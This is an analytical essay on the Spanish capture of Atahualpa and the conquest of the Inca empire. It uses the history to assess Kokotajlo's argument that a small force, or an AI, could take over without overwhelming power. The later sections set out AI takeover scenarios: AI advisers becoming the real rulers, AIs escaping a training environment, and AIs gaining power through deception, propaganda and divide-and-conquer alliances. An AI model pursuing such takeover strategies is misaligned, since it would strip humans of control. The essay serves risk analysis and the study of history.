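# Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa as a precedent for AI takeover by a small force

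## What happened at Cajamarca, and how did Spain come to rule the Inca empire?

On 16 November 1532, about 168 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa from among his retinue in Cajamarca, a highland town in what is now northern Peru. Forty years later, Spain destroyed the last independent Inca state. The capture comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because it looks like a case of a tiny force taking over a huge society. AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world, or a large part of it, against the will of the people who held it. In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited Pizarro, among other conquerors, to argue that an AI could do this without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. How good a precedent the capture is depends partly on what Pizarro's men did themselves and what other people did later.

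### The empire and the company

In 1532 the Inca empire ran along the Andes from Ecuador to central Chile and held perhaps 8 to 10 million people. The Inca themselves came from around Cuzco, in the southern highlands, and had conquered most of this territory in about a century. Many of their subjects kept their own languages and local lords. The state held them together with appointed governors, garrisons, storehouses, paved roads and relays of runners. Atahualpa told his captors that the runners could get a message from Cajamarca to Cuzco in five days.

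Huayna Capac, the last ruler of the undivided empire, died in an epidemic in the 1520s while he was in the north. His son Huascar succeeded him in Cuzco, and another son, Atahualpa, stayed behind in Quito, as the historian Si Sheppard recounts in *The Inca Civil War*. Much of their father's army was also in the north and sided with Atahualpa. After some years of uneasy peace, the brothers went to war. Atahualpa told the Spaniards that Huascar had attacked him first, but he had an interest in saying so. His generals Quisquis and Chalcuchima fought their way south, took Cuzco in 1532 and captured Huascar. Pizarro heard the news from Atahualpa's messengers on his way to Cajamarca.

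Pizarro came with a contract from the Spanish crown. The anthropologist R. Alan Covey writes in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* that in 1529 Charles V approved the colonisation of Peru by 250 Spaniards, who were to settle on the coast and approach native rulers peacefully. Pizarro sailed with fewer men than the contract specified, and went inland after Atahualpa when he should have been settling the coast. The crown did not pay his men, who served for a share of whatever they took. At San Miguel, the one town he founded in 1532, he melted down gold that local chiefs had given him, set aside the king's fifth, and borrowed the rest from his soldiers to pay the freight on his supply ships.

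The usual count of the company at Cajamarca is 62 horsemen and 106 foot soldiers, with about a dozen handguns and four small cannon. There may have been fewer firearms, since Francisco de Xerez, Pizarro's secretary, mentioned only three men with guns and some twenty crossbowmen at a muster on the march. The count leaves out the Andean interpreters and servants who travelled with the company, and the 65 or so Spaniards who stayed at San Miguel.

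### 15 and 16 November 1532

Pizarro left San Miguel on 24 September, and he and Atahualpa exchanged envoys throughout the march. Pizarro sent word to Atahualpa that he came as a friend and brother and would help him in his wars. He told people along the road that he was coming to help Huascar, according to *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru*, by his young kinsman Pedro Pizarro. One of Atahualpa's envoys walked from Spaniard to Spaniard, testing their strength and asking to see their swords. He reported about 190 men, whom he described as robbers who would run when they saw a real army. Atahualpa left the mountain passes open. Francisco's brother Hernando Pizarro wrote in his 1533 *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo* that defenders could very easily have stopped the Spaniards there.

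The Spaniards reached Cajamarca late on Friday 15 November. The town was nearly empty, and Atahualpa's tents covered the slopes about a league away. Pizarro sent the captain Hernando de Soto to the camp with a small party of horsemen, then Hernando Pizarro with twenty more. They found Atahualpa sitting on a low stool, surrounded by women and chiefs. He kept his eyes down and let a chief answer for him until Hernando Pizarro arrived. Then he complained about what the Spaniards had done to the chiefs on the coast and proposed that they help his troops against some rebels. Hernando replied that ten horsemen would be enough for the whole country, and Atahualpa smiled "like a man who did not think so much of us". He gave them maize beer, which Covey reads as an Inca sign that the strangers were now his subjects. He agreed to visit Pizarro the next day.

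Pizarro used the night and the morning to prepare an ambush. Cajamarca's main square was walled, with long halls facing onto it, and he hid the horsemen in the halls. The gunner Pedro de Candia took the artillery and the trumpets into a small stone fort beside the square. Pizarro kept about twenty foot soldiers with him to take Atahualpa alive, and everyone was to stay hidden until the guns fired. The Spaniards hung bells on the horses to make the animals more frightening. The men were frightened too, and Pedro Pizarro had heard that many of them wet themselves without noticing while they waited.

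The Spaniards waited most of the day. Atahualpa first sent word that he would come armed, since they had come armed to his camp. In the afternoon he stopped short of the town, pitched tents, and proposed to finish the journey in the morning. Pizarro begged him to come to supper, and Atahualpa agreed, saying he would come unarmed. He left his armed men on the plain and went on with a retinue that Hernando Pizarro estimated at five or six thousand, carrying only slings and small darts under their shirts. Men in chequered livery went ahead, singing and sweeping the road. Nobles carried Atahualpa on a litter lined with parrot feathers and plated with gold and silver.

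Atahualpa saw no Spaniards in the square. Then Vicente de Valverde, a Dominican friar, walked out with an interpreter and a religious book. He told Atahualpa about the Christian faith and called on him to submit to it and, according to Pedro Pizarro, to the Spanish king. Atahualpa asked to see the book, threw it to the ground, and said that the Spaniards must first give back everything they had taken in his land. Valverde returned to Francisco Pizarro, who gave the signal to attack.

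Candia fired, the trumpets sounded, and the horsemen rode out into a packed enclosure. People crushed one another trying to get away, and eventually broke down part of the wall. Pizarro and his foot soldiers cut their way to the litter. They killed the bearers, but other men stepped in and held the litter up until seven or eight Spaniards pushed it over from one side. Pizarro got a cut on the hand while keeping one of his own soldiers from stabbing Atahualpa. No Spaniard died. Xerez thought the fighting lasted about half an hour.

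The horsemen chased the survivors across the plain until dark. The armed men outside the town did not fight, and many fled. Hernando Pizarro attributed this to nightfall. He also wrote that the camp was as full the next morning as if no one were missing, and that his brother Francisco told everyone there to go home.

### How far the accounts agree

The four accounts below differ a great deal in their numbers.

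| Account | Spaniards | Atahualpa's army | People in the square | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernando Pizarro, 1533 | 60 horse, 90 foot | no figure | 5,000–6,000 | no figure |
| Xerez, 1534 | 62 horse, 102 foot | 30,000 to over 40,000 | no figure | 2,000 |
| Titu Cusi Yupanqui, in *Instruccion del Inca Don Diego de Castro Titu Cusi Yupanqui*, 1570 | 40–50 horsemen | no figure | over 10,000 | all but 200 or fewer |
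| Pedro Pizarro, 1571 | about 200 | over 40,000 | no figure | no figure |

Cristóbal de Mena, the soldier usually credited with an anonymous account printed in 1534, put the dead at six or seven thousand. About twenty years later, Inca nobles in Cuzco remembered an army of about 87,000 fighting men and another 30,000 attendants. Nobody on either side was able to count. The retinue figure is probably the most reliable of these, since Hernando Pizarro watched the retinue arrive and wrote within about a year. The army certainly numbered in the tens of thousands, but the sources don't allow a more precise figure.

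Titu Cusi, the son of Atahualpa's half-brother Manco Inca, gives the only Inca account in the table. He ruled the surviving Inca state when he told his story to a Spanish missionary in 1570, and a mestizo assistant wrote it down, according to the publisher of the English translation, *An Inca Account of the Conquest of Peru*. In his version, two Spaniards visited Atahualpa some time before the capture. He offered one of them maize beer in a gold cup, and the man poured it out. When they then showed him a letter or book and called it the word of God and the king, he threw it aside and told them to go. At Cajamarca the Spaniards slighted his beer again. Atahualpa got up angry and shouted as if he meant to kill them, and the Spaniards took the four gates of the square. His people had brought knives and lassos to catch and butcher the horses, which they took for a new kind of llama. The Spaniards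 killed them "como quien mata a ouejas", as one kills sheep.

Both sides had reasons to slant the story. The Spaniards needed a lawful cause for attacking a ruler who had come to supper. In Xerez's account, Pizarro tells Atahualpa that God permitted his fall because he came with so large an army and threw down the book. The witnesses disagree about where this happened. Xerez and Hernando Pizarro put the scene with the book in the middle of the square, and Pedro Pizarro puts it before Atahualpa entered. Titu Cusi was petitioning the king of Spain on the ground that his own father had been the rightful Inca, which made Atahualpa a usurper whom he had no reason to flatter. These hostile accounts still agree on the main point, which makes it more credible. The Spaniards sprang an attack in an enclosed space on a crowd that had not come equipped to fight and hardly fought. Covey therefore objects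 to the word "battle" and calls the attack a violent betrayal of diplomacy that was still under way.

### From the ransom to the fall of Cuzco, 1532–1533

The morning after the capture, Pizarro held Atahualpa hostage but did not control the empire. Covey thinks the Spaniards understood this. They commonly held powerful men for ransom in their wars, and Spanish forces had recently done it to the king of France and the pope. Pizarro's men had also learned from coastal lords and messengers, before reaching Cajamarca, that Huascar was the acknowledged Inca in Cuzco.

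Atahualpa offered to fill a room with gold to a line half again as high as a man, and to give a great quantity of silver, within two months. The room was 22 feet by 17 according to Xerez, but Hernando Pizarro remembered it as twice as long as it was wide. The gold took much longer than two months to arrive. In captivity, Atahualpa continued to hold court, receive chiefs and send out orders. He ordered the killing of his brother Huascar, whom Francisco Pizarro might otherwise have put on the throne. Pedro Pizarro writes that Atahualpa first tested Francisco's reaction by weeping and claiming that his captains had already killed Huascar without his knowledge, and sent the real order only when Francisco told him not to worry. Small Spanish parties travelled on Atahualpa's authority. Hernando rode to the coastal shrine of Pachacamac with about two dozen men, and three others went to look at Cuzco.

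In April 1533 Pizarro's business partner, Diego de Almagro, arrived at Cajamarca with reinforcements. About 150 men and 84 horses had landed on the coast over the winter, roughly doubling the company. Until then, the original 168 men had been on their own for five months. In that time they captured Atahualpa, held him, and collected much of the ransom that he ordered his subjects to bring. They had not yet fought an Inca army in the field, and the country still obeyed Atahualpa.

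The Spaniards melted down the treasure and divided it. Hernando put a horseman's share at nine thousand castellanos of gold in the last lines of his letter, which appear in *Return from Lands of Incas* (2012). Instead of releasing Atahualpa, the Spaniards garrotted him on 26 July 1533 after a hasty trial. Pizarro's secretary, Pedro Sancho, writes in *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* that they executed him for plotting an attack. Covey finds little evidence for the charge. Titu Cusi does describe such a plot, but he had his own case to make against Atahualpa, so his account is weak evidence.

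Pizarro now needed another Inca to rule through, so he crowned Tupac Huallpa, a brother of both Atahualpa and Huascar. Roughly 300 Spaniards left Cajamarca on 11 August and fought several battles against Atahualpa's former troops on the way south. Tupac Huallpa died on the march. Near Cuzco another brother, Manco Inca, joined them. Manco belonged to the side that Atahualpa had beaten, and Titu Cusi claimed that Manco brought more than a hundred thousand men. Pizarro entered Cuzco on 15 November 1533, a year after he reached Cajamarca, and then made Manco ruler.

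### Manco's war and the wars among the Spaniards, 1534–1572

News of the gold brought more Spaniards. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, the governor of Guatemala, landed in the north with some 500 men, and Almagro paid him to go home and leave the troops behind. Pedro Pizarro writes in his second volume that many of them soon thought little of Peru. In 1535 they set off with Almagro for Chile, hoping to find another Peru. By then there were perhaps two or three thousand Spaniards in the country, and they had towns, and ports through which others could arrive.

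Manco Inca had accepted the Spaniards as allies, but they treated him as a servant. In 1536 he led a widespread revolt against them. His forces besieged Cuzco for about a year, but fewer than 200 Spaniards and their Andean allies held the city. His forces also attacked Lima, Pizarro's new capital on the coast, and failed to take it. According to the chronicler Pedro de Cieza de León, in *Guerras civiles del Perú I* (2018 edition), Pizarro set out from Lima for Cuzco with more than 400 Spaniards, well over twice the number he had taken to Cajamarca. Manco Inca withdrew into the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, northwest of Cuzco, and kept an Inca state going there.

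The Spaniards then fought one another. Almagro returned from Chile empty-handed and seized Cuzco in 1537. Hernando Pizarro defeated him the next year and put him to death. Almagro's followers murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541. Manco Inca sheltered some of them at Vilcabamba, and they later murdered him. Gonzalo Pizarro, another brother, rebelled against the crown and held most of Peru until a royal army of well over a thousand men beat him in 1548. That victory gave the king's officials firm control over the conquerors, but Manco Inca's sons held Vilcabamba against them for another generation. In 1572 the viceroy Francisco de Toledo sent an army to take it. His soldiers caught the last Inca, Tupac Amaru, as he fled into the forest, and Toledo had him beheaded in the main square of Cuzco.

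## What does Kokotajlo argue that the conquest shows?

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used the conquest to argue against an assumption about how powerful an AI would have to be to take over the world. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published the post on 29 February 2020, and it also appeared on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo wrote it in a day from Wikipedia articles. He warned that he was not a historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI even if they are suggestive.

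### The combined-strength view

In a comment under the post, Kokotajlo explained that he was answering the claim that an entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. He had heard this from several people, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. On this view, an AI could take over in only two ways. It could start with a great deal of power, perhaps because a state like China or the United States backed it, or it could grow much faster than everyone else for a while. People who hold the view think such rapid growth is unlikely because they expect AI progress to happen in many places at once.

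Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already described a related argument, that coalitions would form against any project that got ahead. Its proponents often cited Christiano, but Christiano's own position was narrower. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war. Christiano doubted only that something smaller, such as a company, could do it. The combined-strength view is therefore Kokotajlo's paraphrase of what he had heard, and at least one of the people he named would have put it differently. Kokotajlo answered Christiano's doubt about smaller actors by arguing that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagined AIs taking over a company that had built or bought them, and the company then taking over the US government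 through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

Kokotajlo disagrees with a view he later called "The China Argument". On this view, an AI would have to be far more capable than the most powerful human to take over the world, because China is far more capable than any one human and still can't do it. Kokotajlo thinks this gets conquest wrong and that history is full of counterexamples. One good counterexample is enough to refute a rule about what takeover always requires. He claims only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large part of the world quickly, which leaves open how often.

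### Why three conquerors?

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. In 1521 he captured the capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, though some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo reckons that Albuquerque had succeeded by 1513.

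Afonso matters a lot to the argument because, according to Kokotajlo, neither plague nor civil war helped him. But he wanted ports and never tried to conquer whole empires, and he got more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro did.

Kokotajlo answers the objection that anyone can find three lucky conquerors in history by pointing out that these three came from the same small region within a few decades, and that dozens of less successful conquerors followed them. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third case, and found one after about twenty minutes of searching. This was a real test of his view, but an easy one, because he was looking for successes. When someone asked him in June 2020 about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved,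 as Pizarro and Cortés nearly did. He added that the Americas had no other empires on the scale of the Aztec and Inca ones for anyone to fail against. If so, we can't learn much from the record about the odds of success.

### Four handicaps

Kokotajlo's summary lists four things that the conquerors managed *despite*, and he draws a lesson about AI from each.

Kokotajlo argues that the conquest shows a group with a tiny share of the world's resources can take over a state. Pizarro took 168 men into an empire of millions. Kokotajlo writes that the conquerors more or less completed their conquests without support from home, and calls them non-state entities that conquered states. In Peru, this is most true of the months before Almagro arrived. Many more Spaniards came later, but Spain as a whole never fought there. Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to speak for a powerful king may have helped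 Pizarro and Cortés get an audience.

Because the conquest depended so much on diplomacy, Kokotajlo suggests picturing an AI takeover as a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, rather than a war of humans against robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

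Kokotajlo argues that the Spaniards' technology and cunning were better than the Inca's, but not by much. Horses, steel armour and gunpowder were new to the Inca, but Manco Inca's forces still wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Kokotajlo's summary overstates the role of guns at Cajamarca by saying that a volley of gunfire killed Atahualpa's retinue. Pizarro had few guns, and his horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing.

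To separate the effect of the equipment from that of the people using it, Kokotajlo imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did, and he thinks the same of Peru. He concludes that something besides technology contributed to the conquests. It can't have been that every conquistador was a born commander, since that would put too much talent in one part of Europe.

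Kokotajlo's non-expert guess is that cunning, by which he means skill in strategy and diplomacy, helped the conquistadors win. They knew when they could get away with breaking their word and how to talk local people into alliances. He thinks they owed this skill mostly to experience. Pizarro had Cortés's example, and the Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands before either man's expedition, while Atahualpa had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro.

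The thought experiment is only an intuition, and it changes more than who has the weapons. Five hundred Mexican warriors would have had old enemies nearby and no reinforcements arriving by ship. Something a little like the thought experiment happened in Peru. Matt Lakeman's blog essay *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) describes Manco Inca's fighters at Vilcabamba using Spanish horses and guns. They still lost the town to an expedition of 300 Spaniards, but by then their enemies had the same weapons and far more practice with them.

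Kokotajlo infers that an AI might be able to take over with better software for piloting drones, breaking into computer systems, analysing military intelligence and producing propaganda, without needing self-replicating nanobots. It would need about the same advantage over its opponents that Pizarro had over his, not unlimited powers of persuasion, and greater intelligence might substitute for experience. In a world full of slightly weaker AIs under human control, an AI somewhat better than the rest might still be able to take over.

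Kokotajlo adds that if he is wrong about the conquerors' cunning, his conclusion gets stronger, because they then won with less of an advantage. That follows only if what helped them win is something an AI would also have. If they won because of luck or an epidemic, his conclusion gets weaker.

Kokotajlo argues that conquerors can succeed despite knowing little at the start. His best example is Cortés, who invaded Mexico on rumours of a rich empire, and he admits that Pizarro knew more. Lakeman describes how some of Pizarro's men landed at the Inca port of Tumbes in 1528, and how the expedition left with local boys to raise as interpreters. When Pizarro returned in 1532, the town was in ruins, and he learned of the civil war through the interpreters. Pizarro learned much of what he needed along the way, and Kokotajlo expects a superhuman AI to be good at that too. His example is an AI that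 knows only a few general facts about its makers, but has worked out that it is in a training environment and hacked its way out.

The Pizarro and Almagro factions fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest. Kokotajlo finds this astonishing, and asks why no Inca leader played the Spaniards off against each other, as the Spaniards had done to the Inca. Lakeman writes that Manco Inca disbanded most of his army just as the two Spanish factions were preparing to fight, when he could have waited for them to wear each other down. Kokotajlo attributes the difference partly to cunning but "mostly other things", and supposes that the Spaniards were united in the ways that mattered. He doesn't say what those ways were, which makes this the least developed part of the post. He still expects AIs to be good at coordinating, and thinks they could conquer the world while competing fiercely with one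 another.

### Takeover as a diplomatic process

Kokotajlo gave a more exact model in a five-minute talk on 28 June 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He described a military takeover as a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you by defeating rivals in battle and offering a better Schelling point than they do. A Schelling point is the option that people settle on because each expects the others to. A provincial lord may detest a new ruler and still obey, because he expects his neighbours to obey and doesn't want to resist alone.

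On this model, a claimant can start with a small force. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, and some rivals change sides without a fight. In an example with invented numbers, a company with a fighting strength of 1,200 enters a country of five lords whose strengths add up to 14,000. It fights them one at a time, weakest first, and the stronger side always wins. For simplicity, the company loses nobody, and half of each beaten lord's men join it.

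| Fight | Company | Lord it fights | All remaining lords together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 | 1,700 | 1,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 11,400 |
| 4 | 3,700 | 3,600 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 5,400 | 5,400 |

The company starts with less than a tenth of its rivals' combined strength and ends up ruling the country. It is never stronger than the remaining lords combined until only one is left. But small changes stop it. If only three in ten of the beaten men join, the company has 1,500 men after its first victory and loses to the next lord. If the two weakest lords team up at the start, it loses at once. So the argument that coalitions will form against a frontrunner is still a serious objection to this model. Kokotajlo's argument requires the rivals to stay divided or to see the danger too late.

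Mexico fits the model well, since Kokotajlo puts native allies at 98% of Cortés's army. Peru fits it differently, because Pizarro made his first big gain by seizing Atahualpa, whom people already obeyed, and then ruled through Incas he had crowned himself. Early in the conquest, the Schelling point helped him more than the snowballing victories did. Some rivals also changed sides. Lakeman describes how Paullu, another son of Huayna Capac, brought 6,000 men to fight for Almagro in 1538, deserted him during the battle, and then reigned as the winners' Inca until he died in 1549.

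In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that on paper he would have expected the conquistadors to beat a force about ten times their size, but they beat empires about 10,000 times bigger. A reader suggested that conquest might work like an epidemic, in that once an advantage passes some threshold, how far it spreads depends mostly on how many people there are to reach. Kokotajlo agreed. Another reader asked why, in that case, no empire had ever conquered the whole world. Kokotajlo answered that messages take longer to cross a bigger empire, and that its rulers find it harder to stay united once their enemies are weak and far away.

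He also told the audience that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military. When they pressed him for a modern equivalent of Spanish armour, he suggested rifles that help soldiers aim.

### What changed after he read the histories

Matthew Barnett and another reader objected that the post had neglected disease. Kokotajlo responded by adding the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He then began reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests. In May 2020 he posted predictions about what he would find, so that surprises would be harder to explain away, and later scored the predictions himself.

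| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, possibly over 50% |
| A smaller Inca population and a civil war, without disease, would have given Pizarro just as good a chance | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro planned his strategy with Cortés's experience in mind | 90% | Yes; he even interviewed Cortés |
| The Inca knew at most vaguely what had happened to the Aztecs | 90% | Yes; they knew nothing |
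| The Aztecs had some disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| The book would show disease helping the Spaniards keep control | 60% | Probably not |

As a reader pointed out, the criteria were vague, and the verdicts come from one old narrative. The verdicts support the part of Kokotajlo's theory about experience better than the part about cunning. He thought the Inca had made at least three serious mistakes that knowledge of Cortés would have prevented: they let Pizarro through their defences, Atahualpa walked unarmed into the ambush, and his people kept obeying him after his capture. Kokotajlo also came to think that horses had mattered more than steel armour, which he had expected to matter most.

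After finishing three history books, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims were correct. His own predictions don't fully support this for Peru. His prediction about disease takes the civil war as given, so it can't show that Pizarro would have succeeded in a peaceful and united empire. His case for dropping "chaos & disruption" has to rest mainly on Afonso and on his reading that Cortés controlled Mexico for some months before smallpox arrived.

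Kokotajlo reviewed his own post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, during LessWrong's winter 2021–22 vote on the best posts of 2020. He said he still endorsed it and that the objection about disease seemed "pretty wrong". He thought people he respected, including some at the funder Open Philanthropy, still assumed that an AI would need god-like powers to take over. To show why this mattered, he cited a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. By Kokotajlo's account, Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance of a takeover even if a misaligned AI had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo also collected his historical posts in a sequence, *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, and named this one among the three most worth reading.

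In 2025 Kokotajlo recommended Lakeman's essay on Peru as excellent. Lakeman agrees that tiny forces won through diplomacy as well as weapons, but he calls the technological gap "vast", whereas Kokotajlo says it was not overwhelming. Lakeman also gives the commanders more credit. He guesses that in 1,000 reruns of Pizarro's conquest with small variations, Pizarro would win 500 times and an average commander of the day perhaps 100, though he admits that he made these numbers up. Even the average commander's one win in ten would be enough to support Kokotajlo's claim that such conquests are occasionally possible. But if the technological gap was vast, Peru is a poor example of winning with a small technological advantage.

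## Why did so few Spaniards win?

Many historians of the conquest think this is the wrong question. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) calls it misleading because it repeats the conquistadors' own story of a few armoured men fighting hordes. The books focus instead on how Spaniards, native peoples and Africans came to fight on the same side.

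In November 1532, before any large Andean force had joined them, Pizarro's 168 men seized Atahualpa while his army was camped nearby, and they survived the winter. That still needs explaining, but whatever explains the capture may not explain the march to Cuzco in 1533 or how the Spaniards held on in 1536.

### The hostage

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond uses the capture to show Europeans' advantages over the Inca. Covey objects that Diamond treats the ambush of a "rebel warlord" as a world-changing battle. Besides ballads of El Cid, the Spaniards had two recent models for ransoming a ruler. Francis I of France, captured at Pavia in 1525, and Pope Clement VII, who surrendered during the sack of Rome in 1527, both paid, made political concessions and went free. Spain did not come to rule France or the Papal States, so capturing a ruler can't by itself explain the conquest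 of an empire.

Covey adds that Atahualpa was the wrong hostage. He had been a military governor in Quito and, in Covey's view, had no legitimate claim to the Inca title. Pizarro found it convenient to treat Atahualpa as the Inca once Huascar was dead. So did later Spanish kings, who by the 1700s were claiming that Charles V had been Atahualpa's direct heir.

This probably understates Atahualpa's power. Although his claim to the throne was weak, his generals held Cuzco, and people brought treasure to Cajamarca on his orders. His weak claim also helped the Spaniards later, when Pizarro killed him and crowned a prince whom the Inca nobility would accept. Charles V did not replace Francis I in this way. The capture therefore explains how the Spaniards survived their first eight months and got rich, and it gave them something to offer Atahualpa's enemies.

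It is less clear how much of the capture was due to skill. Lamana (2005), in *Beyond Exotization and Likeness*, asks why Atahualpa exposed himself to dangerous looters, and why the Spaniards didn't attack straight away if their ambush was ready. He concludes that the confrontation in the square came at the end of a long series of improvised moves by people who were deeply uncertain about each other. If so, the capture owed more to luck and less to the example Pizarro had from Mexico than it seems to.

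### The people who marched to Cuzco

After July 1533 the Spaniards no longer had Atahualpa to protect them. They still marched through the middle of the empire and lost only five or six men, all in one battle at Vilcaconga, a few days before reaching Cuzco. *Re-Visualizing History* (Mikecz, 2026) argues that the march was more an escorted journey than an invasion, and estimates how many people took part.

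No author of the time counted the non-Europeans on the march, so Mikecz starts from the gold and silver that the Spaniards recorded leaving Cajamarca, which weighed at least 17,000 kg. He reckons that moving it took at least 1,000 porters, at 17 kg each. Others had to carry the food, water and supplies. Tupac Huallpa, as the newly crowned Inca, would have travelled with an army and a large household. Royal women were also on the march, according to later petitions and trial testimony. Provincial militias joined for part of the way, along with servants and slaves from Central America and Africa. Mikecz concludes that the 300 to 500 Spaniards probably travelled with more than 10,000 other people.

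The treasure accounts for only a tenth of that total, and llamas may have carried some of it. Much of the rest depends on what Andean communities said later. The best evidence comes from the Huanca, who lived around Jauja, about halfway along the route. In 1972 the Peruvian historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published testimony they gave between 1558 and 1561, in which they recalled supplying several thousand porters and fighters for the march. They also said one of their lords had gone ahead to prepare the way.

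The Huanca kept accounts on knotted cords called khipus, or quipus, and later read them out to Spanish officials. One transcript, the Khipu Field Guide's *Memoria de los indios que yo Don Jerónimo Guacrapaucar di al marquez*, covers what the lord Jerónimo Guacrapaucar gave Pizarro from the time he left Cajamarca. It begins with 596 men and 119 women lost on the journey, then lists gold, silver and 80 pieces of fine cloth. Another, the Khipu Field Guide's *Memoria de lo que Sulichaque, cacique principal que fue del repartimiento*, begins with 261 men loaded with maize, potatoes and quinoa.

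The Huanca lords wanted rewards from the crown, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Guacrapaucar's numbers also look odd, since he gives 596 for the men lost, the pesos of gold and the pesos of silver. But the records existed before the testimony of 1558. The historian Karen Spalding notes that around 1553 a lord in the province of Jauja showed Cieza de León the cords that recorded everything he had given the Spaniards since Pizarro entered the valley. "Several thousand" Huanca seems believable. The total of 10,000 is a reasonable guess, but it could be off by a lot in either direction.

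These people had their own reasons for helping. The Cañari, in the north, had sided with Huascar, and Atahualpa punished them brutally for it. They sent a delegation to the coast to meet the Spaniards. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira 2003) collects testimony about Cañari and Chachapoya support for the Spaniards. Dyck reports that the historian Matthew Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often started the alliances themselves. According to *An Ethno-Spatial History of Conquest* (Mikecz 2016), Andean lances killed most of the native people who died in the fighting.

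The allies explain the march and much of what came after it, but not the ambush. According to Mikecz, many Andean peoples and some Inca factions negotiated their alliances at Cajamarca in early 1533, when the Spaniards already held Atahualpa. Some of them might never have come forward if the ambush had failed.

### Horses and steel

The argument that the Spaniards won because of their weapons starts with how few of them died. None died at Cajamarca, where they had almost no Andean help, and very few died on the march. Andean fighters relied on slings, clubs and spears, which did little against steel armour, and the fighters couldn't outrun a horse on open ground. Mikecz, who plays down the Spaniards' role, still calls horses their "one unequivocal military advantage". He reports that military historians, from William Prescott in 1847 to John Guilmartin in 1991, also stressed how slow the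 Inca were to develop tactics against cavalry.

Manco's war is a better test of this than Cajamarca, where the people in the square had not come equipped to fight. In 1536 Manco's men blocked and flooded the streets of Cuzco, dug holes in them and destroyed bridges, which forced the Spaniards to dismount. Pizarro sent five expeditions in a row from Lima to relieve the city. Inca armies wiped out four of them and chased the leader of the fifth back to the coast.

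John Hemming, whose *Conquest of the Incas* (1970) was long the standard history, attributed these defeats to the steepness of the central Andes, where he thought horses and Spanish weapons lost their value. Mikecz answers that the Inca caught some of the columns on the same roads that Pizarro had used easily in 1533. In that year the people along the road fed the Spaniards, carried their loads and brought them news of what lay ahead. By 1536 many of them had turned against the Spaniards. Francisco de Morgovejo, who led one of the defeated columns, was ambushed repeatedly because nobody warned him.

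This is a good argument that neither terrain nor weapons alone explain the outcome. It is a weaker argument that local support made the difference, because several other things changed too.

| | March of 1533 | Relief columns of 1536 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish weapons | Horses, steel, a few guns | Much the same |
| Route | Highland road to Cuzco | Some of the same roads |
| People along the way | Gave food, porters and news | Many hostile |
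| Inca leadership | Atahualpa dead, his general Chalcuchima a prisoner | Manco Inca directing one campaign |
| Inca experience of horses | Less than a year | More than three years |
| Result | Five or six Spaniards killed | Four columns destroyed, a fifth driven back |

Manco had also spent more than two years beside the Spaniards and had seen how they fought. Morgovejo's column was small, which would have made it easier to trap regardless of what the villagers thought of it. Two campaigns are too few to show how much each of these changes contributed.

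The Inca learned fast. Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* (2020), as Dyck describes it, has examples of Incas capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Mumford (2022), in a review also titled *Inca Apocalypse*, says the book rests on the idea that the two societies were more alike than people assume, with broadly similar technologies. That may be fair for farming and government, but it is hard to accept for war in 1532, when only the Spanish had steel and horses.

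Even in 1536 the Spaniards kept some of their Andean allies. Thousands of Andeans helped them hold Cuzco, and Manco's brother Paullu and an Inca general named Pascac fought to protect the colony. Manco's war probably shows that a small group of Spaniards with horses and steel was very hard to kill when Andeans were feeding and guiding it, but much easier to kill when it was alone in a ravine.

### Three claims about disease

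People who say that disease conquered Peru may mean that an epidemic killed Huayna Capac and so caused the civil war, that the epidemic was smallpox, or that it killed too many people for the empire to defend itself. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

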